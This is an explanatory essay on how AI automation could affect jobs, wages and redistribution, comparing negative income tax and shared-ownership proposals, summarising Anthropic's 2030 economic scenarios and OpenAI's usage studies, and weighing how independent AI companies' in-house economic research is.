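Trammell also argues that if machines were productive enough to automate much of the economy, savings would earn high returns and machine-made goods would get cheaper. At a 30% annual return, $10,000 would grow to about $37,000 in five years. But people with no savings would gain nothing from those returns, and they would still need money for rent even if machine-made goods were cheap. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) make the same point about people who enter the transition with little saved.

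Imas is more worried about a slow "drip", which he takes to be Kinder's scenario. In that scenario, few people are out of work for long, but many move to jobs that pay less, as the telephone operators did. Governments spent money quickly when COVID struck, and Imas thinks a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would also count as an emergency. But pay that slips a little each year might never prompt a response.

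Compensating the losers precisely would also be politically difficult. Patel gave the example of a laid-off Meta employee who had been earning $200,000. A government that paid this person $200,000 a year would have to justify it to people who work full-time for much less. A negative income tax avoids the problem by giving the former Meta employee $12,000, the same as anyone else without earnings. But $12,000 is only 6% of the old salary and wouldn't cover many mortgages.

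### Payments or ownership?

Imas worries about what a universal basic income would do to politics. People can currently support themselves by selling their labour. If they lived on a government payment instead, whoever won the next election could take it away. He told Patel that a negative income tax, the policy at the centre of the group's strategy, has the same weakness, so it could fail the test of agency.

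The alternative he discussed is universal basic capital, in which people own shares and live partly on the returns. Trammell and his colleague Anson Ho rank such schemes by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income.

| Scheme | What people receive | How they can influence the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Cash | They vote for politicians, who tax and regulate companies |
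| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder, wherever the company moves |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | They vote as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares and a device that controls some equipment | They can also shut down or even destroy the equipment |

The kill switch is meant to replace the strike. Workers can stop production by staying home, but that threat has no effect if robots do all the work. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea might sound "cartoonish" and could be very dangerous if done badly. They include it mainly to show how far control could go.

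This draws on an argument about why democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution. Employers needed literate workers living close together in cities, and such workers could organise strikes and demand the vote. If owners stop needing workers, democracy and the welfare state may lose some of their support. But Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already pay large sums to people whose labour isn't worth much to employers, especially the elderly. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners have working relatives and most workers expect to become pensioners. Those ties might not protect a whole population that had stopped working.

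Trammell and Ho give three reasons why giving people cash and letting them buy shares if they want might not be enough. People may save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership also protects people other than the owners, by making it harder for a few very rich people to dominate politics. And a large fund may be able to invest in private companies that small investors can't.

But ownership is slow to build. To provide $12,000 a year at a return of 4%, each person would need $300,000 of capital. If the government put $3,000 a year into everyone's account and reinvested the returns, that would take about 41 years. At a return of 15%, each person would need only $80,000, which would take under 12 years. Imas said that universal basic capital wouldn't help with a crisis six months away and that countries would probably end up with several layers of policy. This is a sensible reason to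 phase the strategy, using a negative income tax for early protection while people build up capital.

Somebody also has to choose which shares to buy. Patel asked what would happen if a government bought Anthropic shares for everyone and an obscure robotics company ended up with all the profits. Imas agreed that this was the main risk.

### Taxing AI wealth

Trammell told Patel that what a government taxes and what it hands out are separate choices. A government that wants everyone to own part of an AI company can levy a broad tax, buy the company's shares and distribute them, instead of seizing them. He thought this would probably be the right approach, and hoped a populist government wouldn't just expropriate whichever company was best known.

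One possible source of revenue is a tax on consumption, such as European value-added tax. Patel worried that taxing capital would discourage investment, and that a wealth tax introduced at 0.5% would rise over time, as American income tax did. A consumption tax avoids discouraging investment, but it collects little from people who reinvest nearly all their income. If a data centre owner makes $1 billion, spends $10 million and reinvests the rest, a 20% consumption tax raises $2 million, or 0.2% of the owner's income. In Trammell's account of the long run, savers like this end up with most of the wealth.

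Imas doubts that a tax on land values could raise enough money. Patel had argued that much of a home's value comes from being close to other people, which would matter less if people were no longer the main source of production.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models at the point of sale. A law firm that had AI review a contract would pay a surcharge based on how much it used the model. Revenue would rise as AI took over more work. But the tax would fall on useful and harmful uses alike, and companies that ran models on their own computers might escape it. It could also penalise a firm for using AI to help its staff as much as for using it to replace them.

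Another objection is that redistribution comes too late, after companies have cut too many jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that sell to one another's workers. In a simple example, replacing a worker saves a firm $10,000 but costs ten firms, including itself, $2,000 each in lost sales. The firm gains $8,000, while the ten firms together lose $10,000. If they all do the same, they all end up worse off.

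In that model, neither a universal basic income nor a tax on capital income fixes the problem, because neither changes what a firm gains from replacing one more worker. Retraining workers and giving them a stake in the company help only partly. A tax on automation fixes it completely. In the example, a tax of $18,000 per replaced worker would make the firm pay for the sales the other nine firms lose.

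This criticism is serious if lost wages mean lost sales. Imas disputed the Citrini scenario by arguing that owners would spend or invest the money that workers lost, so other firms would gain customers. If so, the harm to other firms would be much smaller, and a large automation tax would hold back useful investment. The danger is greater if layoffs come quickly, before owners have spent or invested the money.

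### Countries outside the AI supply chain

A national tax system can share out only the AI wealth that the country is able to tax. The Netherlands makes chip-making machines and Taiwan makes chips, but Nigeria has no comparable position in the supply chain. Imas told Patel that economists, including himself, had badly neglected developing countries. In his worst case, these countries lose their export markets to automation and miss out on the profits from AI.

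Trammell mainly advises poor countries to buy shares in the AI economy now, either through a sovereign wealth fund or by subsidising citizens' own investments. He thinks the messy middle could be wider for these countries because they have so little saved. If a fund worth $500 per person grew tenfold, each person's share would be worth $5,000, which is a lot in a poor country but not enough to replace a lifetime's wages. Buying the shares would also use money that the country could spend on schools or clinics.

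The strategy works only if ordinary investors can buy shares in the companies that profit. Patel worried that too much of the value was in private firms. Trammell replied that private firms made up well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding very small ones, and that he expected the leading AI companies to go public soon.

Imas contrasted electricity with social media. Everybody needs electricity, but most of the benefit went to the businesses and households that used it rather than to the companies that sold it. With social media, the platforms kept most of the profits. If AI turns out like electricity, a country could get its part of the gains by buying a broad index of shares. Imas thought freely available models could push AI in that direction if they stayed only six to nine months behind the best ones. Trammell pointed out that closer competition leaves developers less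 room to slow down for safety. He would accept a clear leader as long as the public owned it widely.

Patel favoured investment over retraining, partly because countries with weak school systems are unlikely to become good at retraining people. Trammell would put investment first but also retrain people, since AI may advance slowly enough for new skills to be worth learning. Imas mentioned that Nigerians use mobile banking much more than Germans do, so poorer countries can sometimes skip a stage of development. A tax like the one Irwin and colleagues propose might also help, since a country that only buys AI could still tax its sale.

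### What a payment can't replace

Income is only part of what people get from a job. The DeepMind Institute has published an essay called *What is work for?*, and four Google DeepMind researchers have reviewed studies of people who lack or don't need ordinary paid work. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* that purely material measures such as a universal basic income are valuable but "highly insufficient".

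They start from Marie Jahoda's theory that work provides, besides income, a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. A study of unemployed Australians found that money problems were the strongest predictor of how people felt. Status, structure and purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not. On this evidence, a payment would deal with the largest cause of distress but leave others in place.

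Losing a job can also be deadly, even in a country with a strong welfare system. When Danish plants closed, the workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later.

In American and Swedish studies, 85–89% of lottery winners kept working, which suggests that people want to work even when they have money. The Swedish evidence is weaker because the average prize was just under $400,000, which would provide less than $16,000 a year at a 4% return. In one American study, the average prize was $7.2 million, and even those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Swedish winners often used the money to work fewer hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave.

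Most retired people are doing well, however. In one study, about 70% of them felt much the same after they stopped working, and none of the groups it identified suffered a permanent decline. Their wellbeing seems to depend on whether they chose to stop. Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they were forced out, and their wellbeing falls much as it does for unemployed people.

Social expectations also affect wellbeing. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Their neighbours now see them as retired rather than jobless. This suggests that losing work could hurt more during a transition, when most other people still have jobs, than in an economy where hardly anyone does.

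Chan and colleagues also look at what could replace a job. Older people benefit from as little as one or two hours of volunteering a week, though healthier and happier people may be more likely to volunteer. Governments can also provide work. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men during the Great Depression, added about a year to their lives and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6%. Public-sector workers in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector workers, but Gulf governments have paid their citizens unusually well for light work, and people who rely on such jobs are vulnerable to state cuts.

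A negative income tax would make it easier to take a small paid job, because people could keep part of the benefit, but it would not create such jobs. Industrial policy might create them if governments directed it at work such as care and teaching, where people may prefer to deal with a human.

### Should an AI company be writing the plan?

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* criticises AI companies' redistribution plans in general. It argues that people usually win a social contract by forcing it on the powerful, and that a plan handed down to a public that hasn't decided what it wants cannot work. It adds that nobody yet knows what the economy will look like after AGI.

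Uncertainty is a weaker objection to this proposal than to most, because Jacobs and Imas chose a strategy meant to cope with very different outcomes. Even if AGI never arrived, a negative income tax would help people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

The objection about power is harder to answer. If Trammell and Ho are right that workers won their political influence partly because employers needed them, people have the most bargaining power while their labour is still valuable. A government could pass a modest negative income tax now and plan to add shared ownership once AI had produced more wealth, but by then voters might find it much harder to make the owners agree.

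## How do rival AI companies study the same question, and how independent is such research?

Anthropic and OpenAI also employ economists to study what AI will do to work and pay. The closest rival to the Google DeepMind group's model is the Anthropic Institute's model of the whole American economy up to 2030. Jack Clark, who heads the institute, co-founded Anthropic and also writes the newsletter *Import AI*.

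Anton Korinek and colleagues released the paper in September 2026 with three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme. They give no probabilities and say they can't yet rule any of them out. Korinek is also an economist at the University of Virginia. Chad Jones, the second author, did the earlier work on weak links that Imas and colleagues build on.

### How automation becomes growth and unemployment

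Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a huge number of separate pieces of work, such as reviewing one contract or taking one patient's history. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. The model leaves out robots, so AI affects carpenters and cleaners only indirectly.

Each scenario starts from how much of the economy's work AI can affect, how much of that work people use it for, and how much more productive it makes them. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of the work by 2030 and people use it for 40% of that, so it plays a part in 12% of all work. In mid-2026 the figure was about 1.4%. AI raises output per hour on those tasks by 57%, which is 0.45 in natural logarithms. The gain in productivity across the economy is then roughly

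labour's share × work affected × use × gain = 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%.

GDP rises by 8.3%, much more than productivity, because AI also makes capital more profitable. Investors respond by building more data centres and machines, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger than it would have been without AI.

Labour's share of income depends on how much of this work AI does without a person. When AI takes over a piece of work completely, the income from it goes to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, AI plays a part in 30% of all work and does 90% of that alone, or 27% of what people used to do. If spending on that work stayed the same, capital would gain 27% of labour's 60% share, about 16 percentage points. But the work becomes 55% cheaper and buyers purchase only about 50% more of it, so spending on it falls by a third and capital gains 11 points. Capital also earns a higher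 return because demand for it grows faster than supply, which adds about 4 points and brings labour's share down to 45%.

Unemployment rises because wages and workers both adjust slowly. As AI takes over office work, wages for the remaining office jobs would have to fall quickly to keep everyone employed. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages close only half of the gap to that lower level in a year, so firms lay people off. Those people then have to look for other kinds of work, and a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician.

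They estimate from American survey data that a job search outside one's own group of occupations is normally 17% as effective as a search within it. They assume this falls to 4% in the extreme scenario, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure it.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
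| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

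In the extreme scenario, the economy is about a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers as a whole earn almost exactly the same. If the economy without AI is 100, workers receive 45% of 132, which is about the 60 they would have earned anyway. The whole gain goes to capital. Cognitive workers lose 31% of their combined pay, and people in other jobs gain nearly the same amount. Making up the cognitive workers' loss would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare, the main American pension and health programmes for older people.

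The 15% is the growth rate in the model's final year. At that rate the economy would double every four and a half years, as Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* points out. But growth would probably slow after that, because AI would already be doing almost half of all cognitive work and would have less left to take over.

### Settings that nobody has measured

The figure of nearly one in five unemployed depends heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. If pay in cognitive jobs adjusted at once, it would fall by 42% in the extreme scenario, and unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6%. If it adjusted very slowly, pay would end up 2.8% higher than without AI and unemployment would reach 24%. Korinek and colleagues chose a speed in between and say economists have no agreed value for it.

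Average pay depends just as much on how easily investors can add capital. In the extreme scenario, it is 9.7% higher than without AI, but it is 9.2% lower if investors add capital more slowly and 30% higher if they can add any amount at the same return.

The three scenarios also tie the speed of AI progress to how much AI replaces people, though the two need not go together. In the extreme scenario, AI improves fastest, replaces people more often, creates no new tasks for them and makes it hardest to switch occupations. Fast progress that mostly helped people do their existing jobs would look quite different, and so would slow progress that mostly replaced them.

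Korinek and colleagues tried one such mixture in a footnote, combining the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a limited supply of capital. GDP was 7.2% higher, but compensating cognitive workers would have taken 84% of the gain. This is close to the "messy middle" that Trammell and Imas thought unlikely.

In the model, research adds little to growth. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to build up. The model also has no feedback from research to better AI, so the modellers have to represent any speed-up in AI's own development by assuming larger gains on each task. Some of the economists who read a draft thought the effect on technological progress was too small. They may be right about mathematics and software, where checking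 a result can take little effort. It is harder to say whether they are right about batteries or medicines, which somebody still has to make and test.

### What do Americans expect?

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new occupation. They then used the model to simulate an economy from each person's answers. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario.

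Saying that Americans expect that scenario would overstate the evidence. Nobody asked them about GDP or unemployment, and only 3,259 people, about 30% of the sample, answered all five questions. The model also needs settings that the survey didn't cover, such as how many new tasks AI creates. Korinek and colleagues took these from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results towards it.

The responses behind the median also varied widely. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task that suited it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3% to 19% above an economy without AI. Anthropic reports 10% for the typical respondent instead of the median result of 8.6%, probably because it ran the model once on typical answers.

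### Dated paths or conditions

Imas and colleagues ask what AI would have to be like for firms to grow, shrink or replace their staff, but they give no dates. A government planning next year's budget would find Anthropic's figures more useful. Those figures would not help a competition authority asking whether one AI firm could take over an industry, because the model behind them has no firms of different sizes.

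Korinek and colleagues treat tasks as poor substitutes for each other, and Imas and colleagues treat skills the same way. Both set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, so the results of both models might not hold if AI makes it easier to replace one kind of work with another.

Each study also fills a gap in the other. The Google DeepMind group has to assume what people could earn outside the market it models. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay in other jobs is a third higher than without AI. Higher pay elsewhere would sooner draw people out of firms that compete with AI, but leaving would hurt them less, provided they could get those other jobs.

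Anthropic's model can also explain why junior workers' employment has fallen by more than their pay. Wages react first if pay is fully flexible, as Imas expects, but employment falls more than pay if pay is slow to adjust.

The Google DeepMind group, in turn, has a reason to doubt Anthropic's smooth curves, because Korinek and colleagues assume that AI spreads gradually through the economy. If coordination improved enough for AI firms to undercut human firms all at once, many people would be looking for work at the same time, and finding a new occupation would be even harder than usual. Anthropic's model could calculate the resulting unemployment, but it couldn't predict the sudden shift that caused it.

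Korinek and colleagues leave out business cycles, financial crises, government responses and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and so put other people out of work. In their model, everyone in a group of occupations earns the same wage, and a manager who becomes an electrician gets an electrician's full pay on the first day. Individual workers' losses are probably larger than the averages suggest.

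Neither model is much use for studying the profits of AI companies. Imas and colleagues assume that computing sells at cost. Korinek and colleagues assume competitive markets and don't separate computing from other capital, so nobody earns extra by having few rivals. These simplifications are common in economics, including among researchers outside the companies. But it is awkward that company economists have left out the part of the problem in which their employers have the largest stake.

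Anthropic's scenarios should soon be easier to check. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading. GDP hardly differs between the scenarios until after 2027, but AI use differs sooner. Korinek and colleagues' curves imply that at the start of 2028 AI would play a part in about 2% of work in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7–8% in the extreme one.

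### What OpenAI's economists do

OpenAI's economists spend most of their time measuring how people use its products. Chief economist Ronnie Chatterji leads the team and was hiring in August 2026, according to *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026).

OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) is the closest that rival companies have come to a forecast. It covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs, and sorts the occupations by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. An occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers want a person, somebody has to be accountable, or lower prices bring in more customers. The first reason is the same idea as Imas's relational sector. The paper doesn't project GDP or wages over time.

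Most of the later work is about usage. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) found that when people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, some of those tasks become a regular part of how they work with AI. In October the team released data that outside researchers can download, covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and described in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar reported that business users were sending three times as many requests to large reasoning models as seven months earlier. That is good evidence of demand, but little evidence of whether the users' firms produced more or employed fewer people.

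More speculative work appears on OpenAI's *Intelligence Age*, an essay platform launched in August 2026. In "The eternal complement", Mokski and Hemanth Asirvatham argue that ideas are worth little without the laboratories, factories and institutions to carry them out, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文*. They expect AI to make execution cheaper at first. If AI then produces ideas faster than anyone can test or build them, energy, equipment and experiments would become the scarce resources instead. Korinek and colleagues have a similar reason for their low estimate of what AI adds through research.

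In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski take up the same subject as the Google DeepMind group. They ask whether AI will make firms smaller or wider, add or remove red tape, give workers more or less say, and widen or narrow pay gaps. The essay came out on 28 October, one day before Imas and colleagues published theirs. OpenAI's essay has no formal model, so it is harder to test, but it is closer to how people in a company talk about their jobs.

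### Which way would a company lean?

An AI company could want its economists to find small job losses, because large ones frighten the public and invite regulation. It could also want them to find enormous growth, because that attracts investors and customers. Because these interests could bias results in opposite directions, a reader can't correct for them by assuming that the truth is worse, or better, than the published figure. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October 2026, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, less than two months after it published a scenario with 15% growth. The timing doesn't show that one influenced the other, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic wasn't saying which scenario was more likely.

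The companies also use economics to argue for policies. Anthropic has an Economic Policy Framework for the US government, with measures for different levels of unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. In its policy paper, Anthropic argues that the central challenge is sharing the gains of growth, since it expects growth to happen on its own. The footnote in which compensation takes 84% of the gain is a counterexample. It appeared in a paper from the same company, which suggests the economists had some freedom, though few readers of the public version will see it.

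There are still good reasons to do this research inside a company. Korinek and colleagues needed to know how often AI works alone. In Anthropic's records, about half of the use of its chat service looks like automation, as does about three-quarters of the use through its programming interface, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. A survey could not easily measure this, because workers may not know how much of a process AI runs.

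Korinek and colleagues also treated the company's data with some caution. An estimate based on conversations with Claude implied that AI made people about five times as productive on a task. The researchers instead started from gains of 35–57%, which are closer to what field trials have found.

Early knowledge of what AI can do is harder to assess. Imas works with people who build the technology, and Legg is a co-author, so the group may choose better questions than outsiders would. But readers can't see what the economists learned in private, and *Organizing Intelligence* carries a notice that it doesn't represent Google's forecasts or product plans.

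The other advantage is influence over the company. In its job listing, Google DeepMind asked for findings that would inform its strategy, and a professor's paper rarely gets attention there. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company acts on such findings.

### What the disclaimers promise

Both groups state that their papers express the authors' views and not necessarily the company's. This disclaimer allows an economist to publish something the company disagrees with, and it protects the company if the economist is wrong. Readers can't tell from it who approved the paper, whether anyone asked for changes, or which other papers never came out.

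Outside posts protect researchers better. Imas is at the University of Chicago, Andrew Koh at Columbia University and Korinek at the University of Virginia, so they have somewhere to go if they fall out with the company. But a university's name also lends a company credibility, and readers can struggle to tell which job a piece of work belongs to. In *Transformative AI* (2026), presented at the Bank of England in June, Korinek listed both the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute as affiliations, and said that the views were his own and the research came from the university.

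Publishing the full method is most useful for checking results that have been published. Korinek and colleagues print all their equations and settings, so anyone can enter the extreme scenario's numbers and get a labour share of about 45%. Anthropic's website also lets people change the main assumptions.

### Have companies put pressure on researchers?

The clearest reported case involves OpenAI. Four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said this was part of why at least two members of its economic research team left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy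 arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened its research, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* reported that the company also said its economists still published rigorous analysis. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff that OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

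Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on WIRED, whose four sources were anonymous. Cunningham's message is stronger evidence because it came from a named person who had done the work. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company but less reassuring for a research team, since economists who also have to supply solutions have a reason to prefer problems their employer can solve.

The complaint is about which studies OpenAI published, and selective publishing can mislead people even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a company's economists finish ten studies and five find harm. If the company publishes the five favourable studies and one that found harm, the public sees harm in only one of six studies.

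For the same reason, OpenAI's many publications in 2026 don't settle whether its research is independent. They include a framework that identifies jobs at risk of automation, which a pure advocacy team might have avoided, but outsiders can't tell how many papers went unpublished.

OpenAI had already moved the economists to another part of the company in October 2024, when it disbanded their AGI Readiness team, which prepared for the effects of advanced AI, Fortune (2024) reported. The move shows that a company can change who supervises its researchers whenever it likes, although a reorganisation isn't censorship.

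In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research in general. Papers on generative AI that the lab considered strategic could be held for six months, and more people had to approve them. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and to the wider research community. The rules seem mainly intended to keep ideas from competitors, so a paper on the theory of firms may be approved more easily than one on a new training method. But the same review could also delay a finding about jobs that would embarrass the company.

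A departure from Anthropic in February 2026 is much weaker evidence and has no known connection to economics. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to CNN (2026). His letter referred only vaguely to the company and gave no reason for leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he was not its head of safety.

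### What would make this research easier to trust?

Companies could announce studies before they know the results and promise to publish whatever they find. They could also say who can block a paper and how many they blocked each year. That would directly address the complaint against OpenAI. A company might reasonably keep a few details private, such as how a particular customer uses its AI, but it could still report that the study existed.

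Outside researchers also need data to check the companies' findings. OpenAI's October release is a good start, but it covers consumers and uses categories that OpenAI chose. If companies automated whole departments, that would show up mainly in business accounts. Researchers could study data from those accounts on secure computers without seeing customers' names, as they already do with some tax and health records. Their agreement with the AI company would have to bar it from vetoing their conclusions.

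Independent checks matter most when a finding also helps sell a product. In a summer pilot, OpenAI's economists studied how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT. Participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*. OpenAI published this estimate alongside plans to expand free access for scientists. The estimate could be right, but people may misjudge how much time they save. A trial that gave some researchers access a few months later than others would be far more convincing.

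Anthropic has done better than most at publishing criticism of its work. It lists 18 economists who commented on a draft, says it didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions, and describes objections it has yet to answer. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. The reviewers included Cunningham and Restrepo. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, so not all the reviewers were external.

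Several reviewers argued that AI could raise the return on capital, and that pay could diverge between the occupations it affects and the rest. In response, Korinek and colleagues added both effects to the model, which made their results less favourable to office workers.

Economists who don't work for companies that sell AI should repeat this kind of work. Carollo and colleagues, who work for the Federal Reserve, found small effects on jobs so far, and Korinek and colleagues describe the current data in much the same way. That agreement makes Anthropic's starting point more believable, but it is not evidence for the paths to 2030. Central bank economists also have employers, and the Federal Reserve paper includes a notice that its conclusions are the authors' alone.

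In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter urging policymakers to prioritize research on AI's economic effects, according to Fortune. The signatories included the economists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman and the technology investors Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman. Public money would let more economists study AI without working for the companies that make it. They would still need those companies' usage data, which a government could require the companies by law to share.
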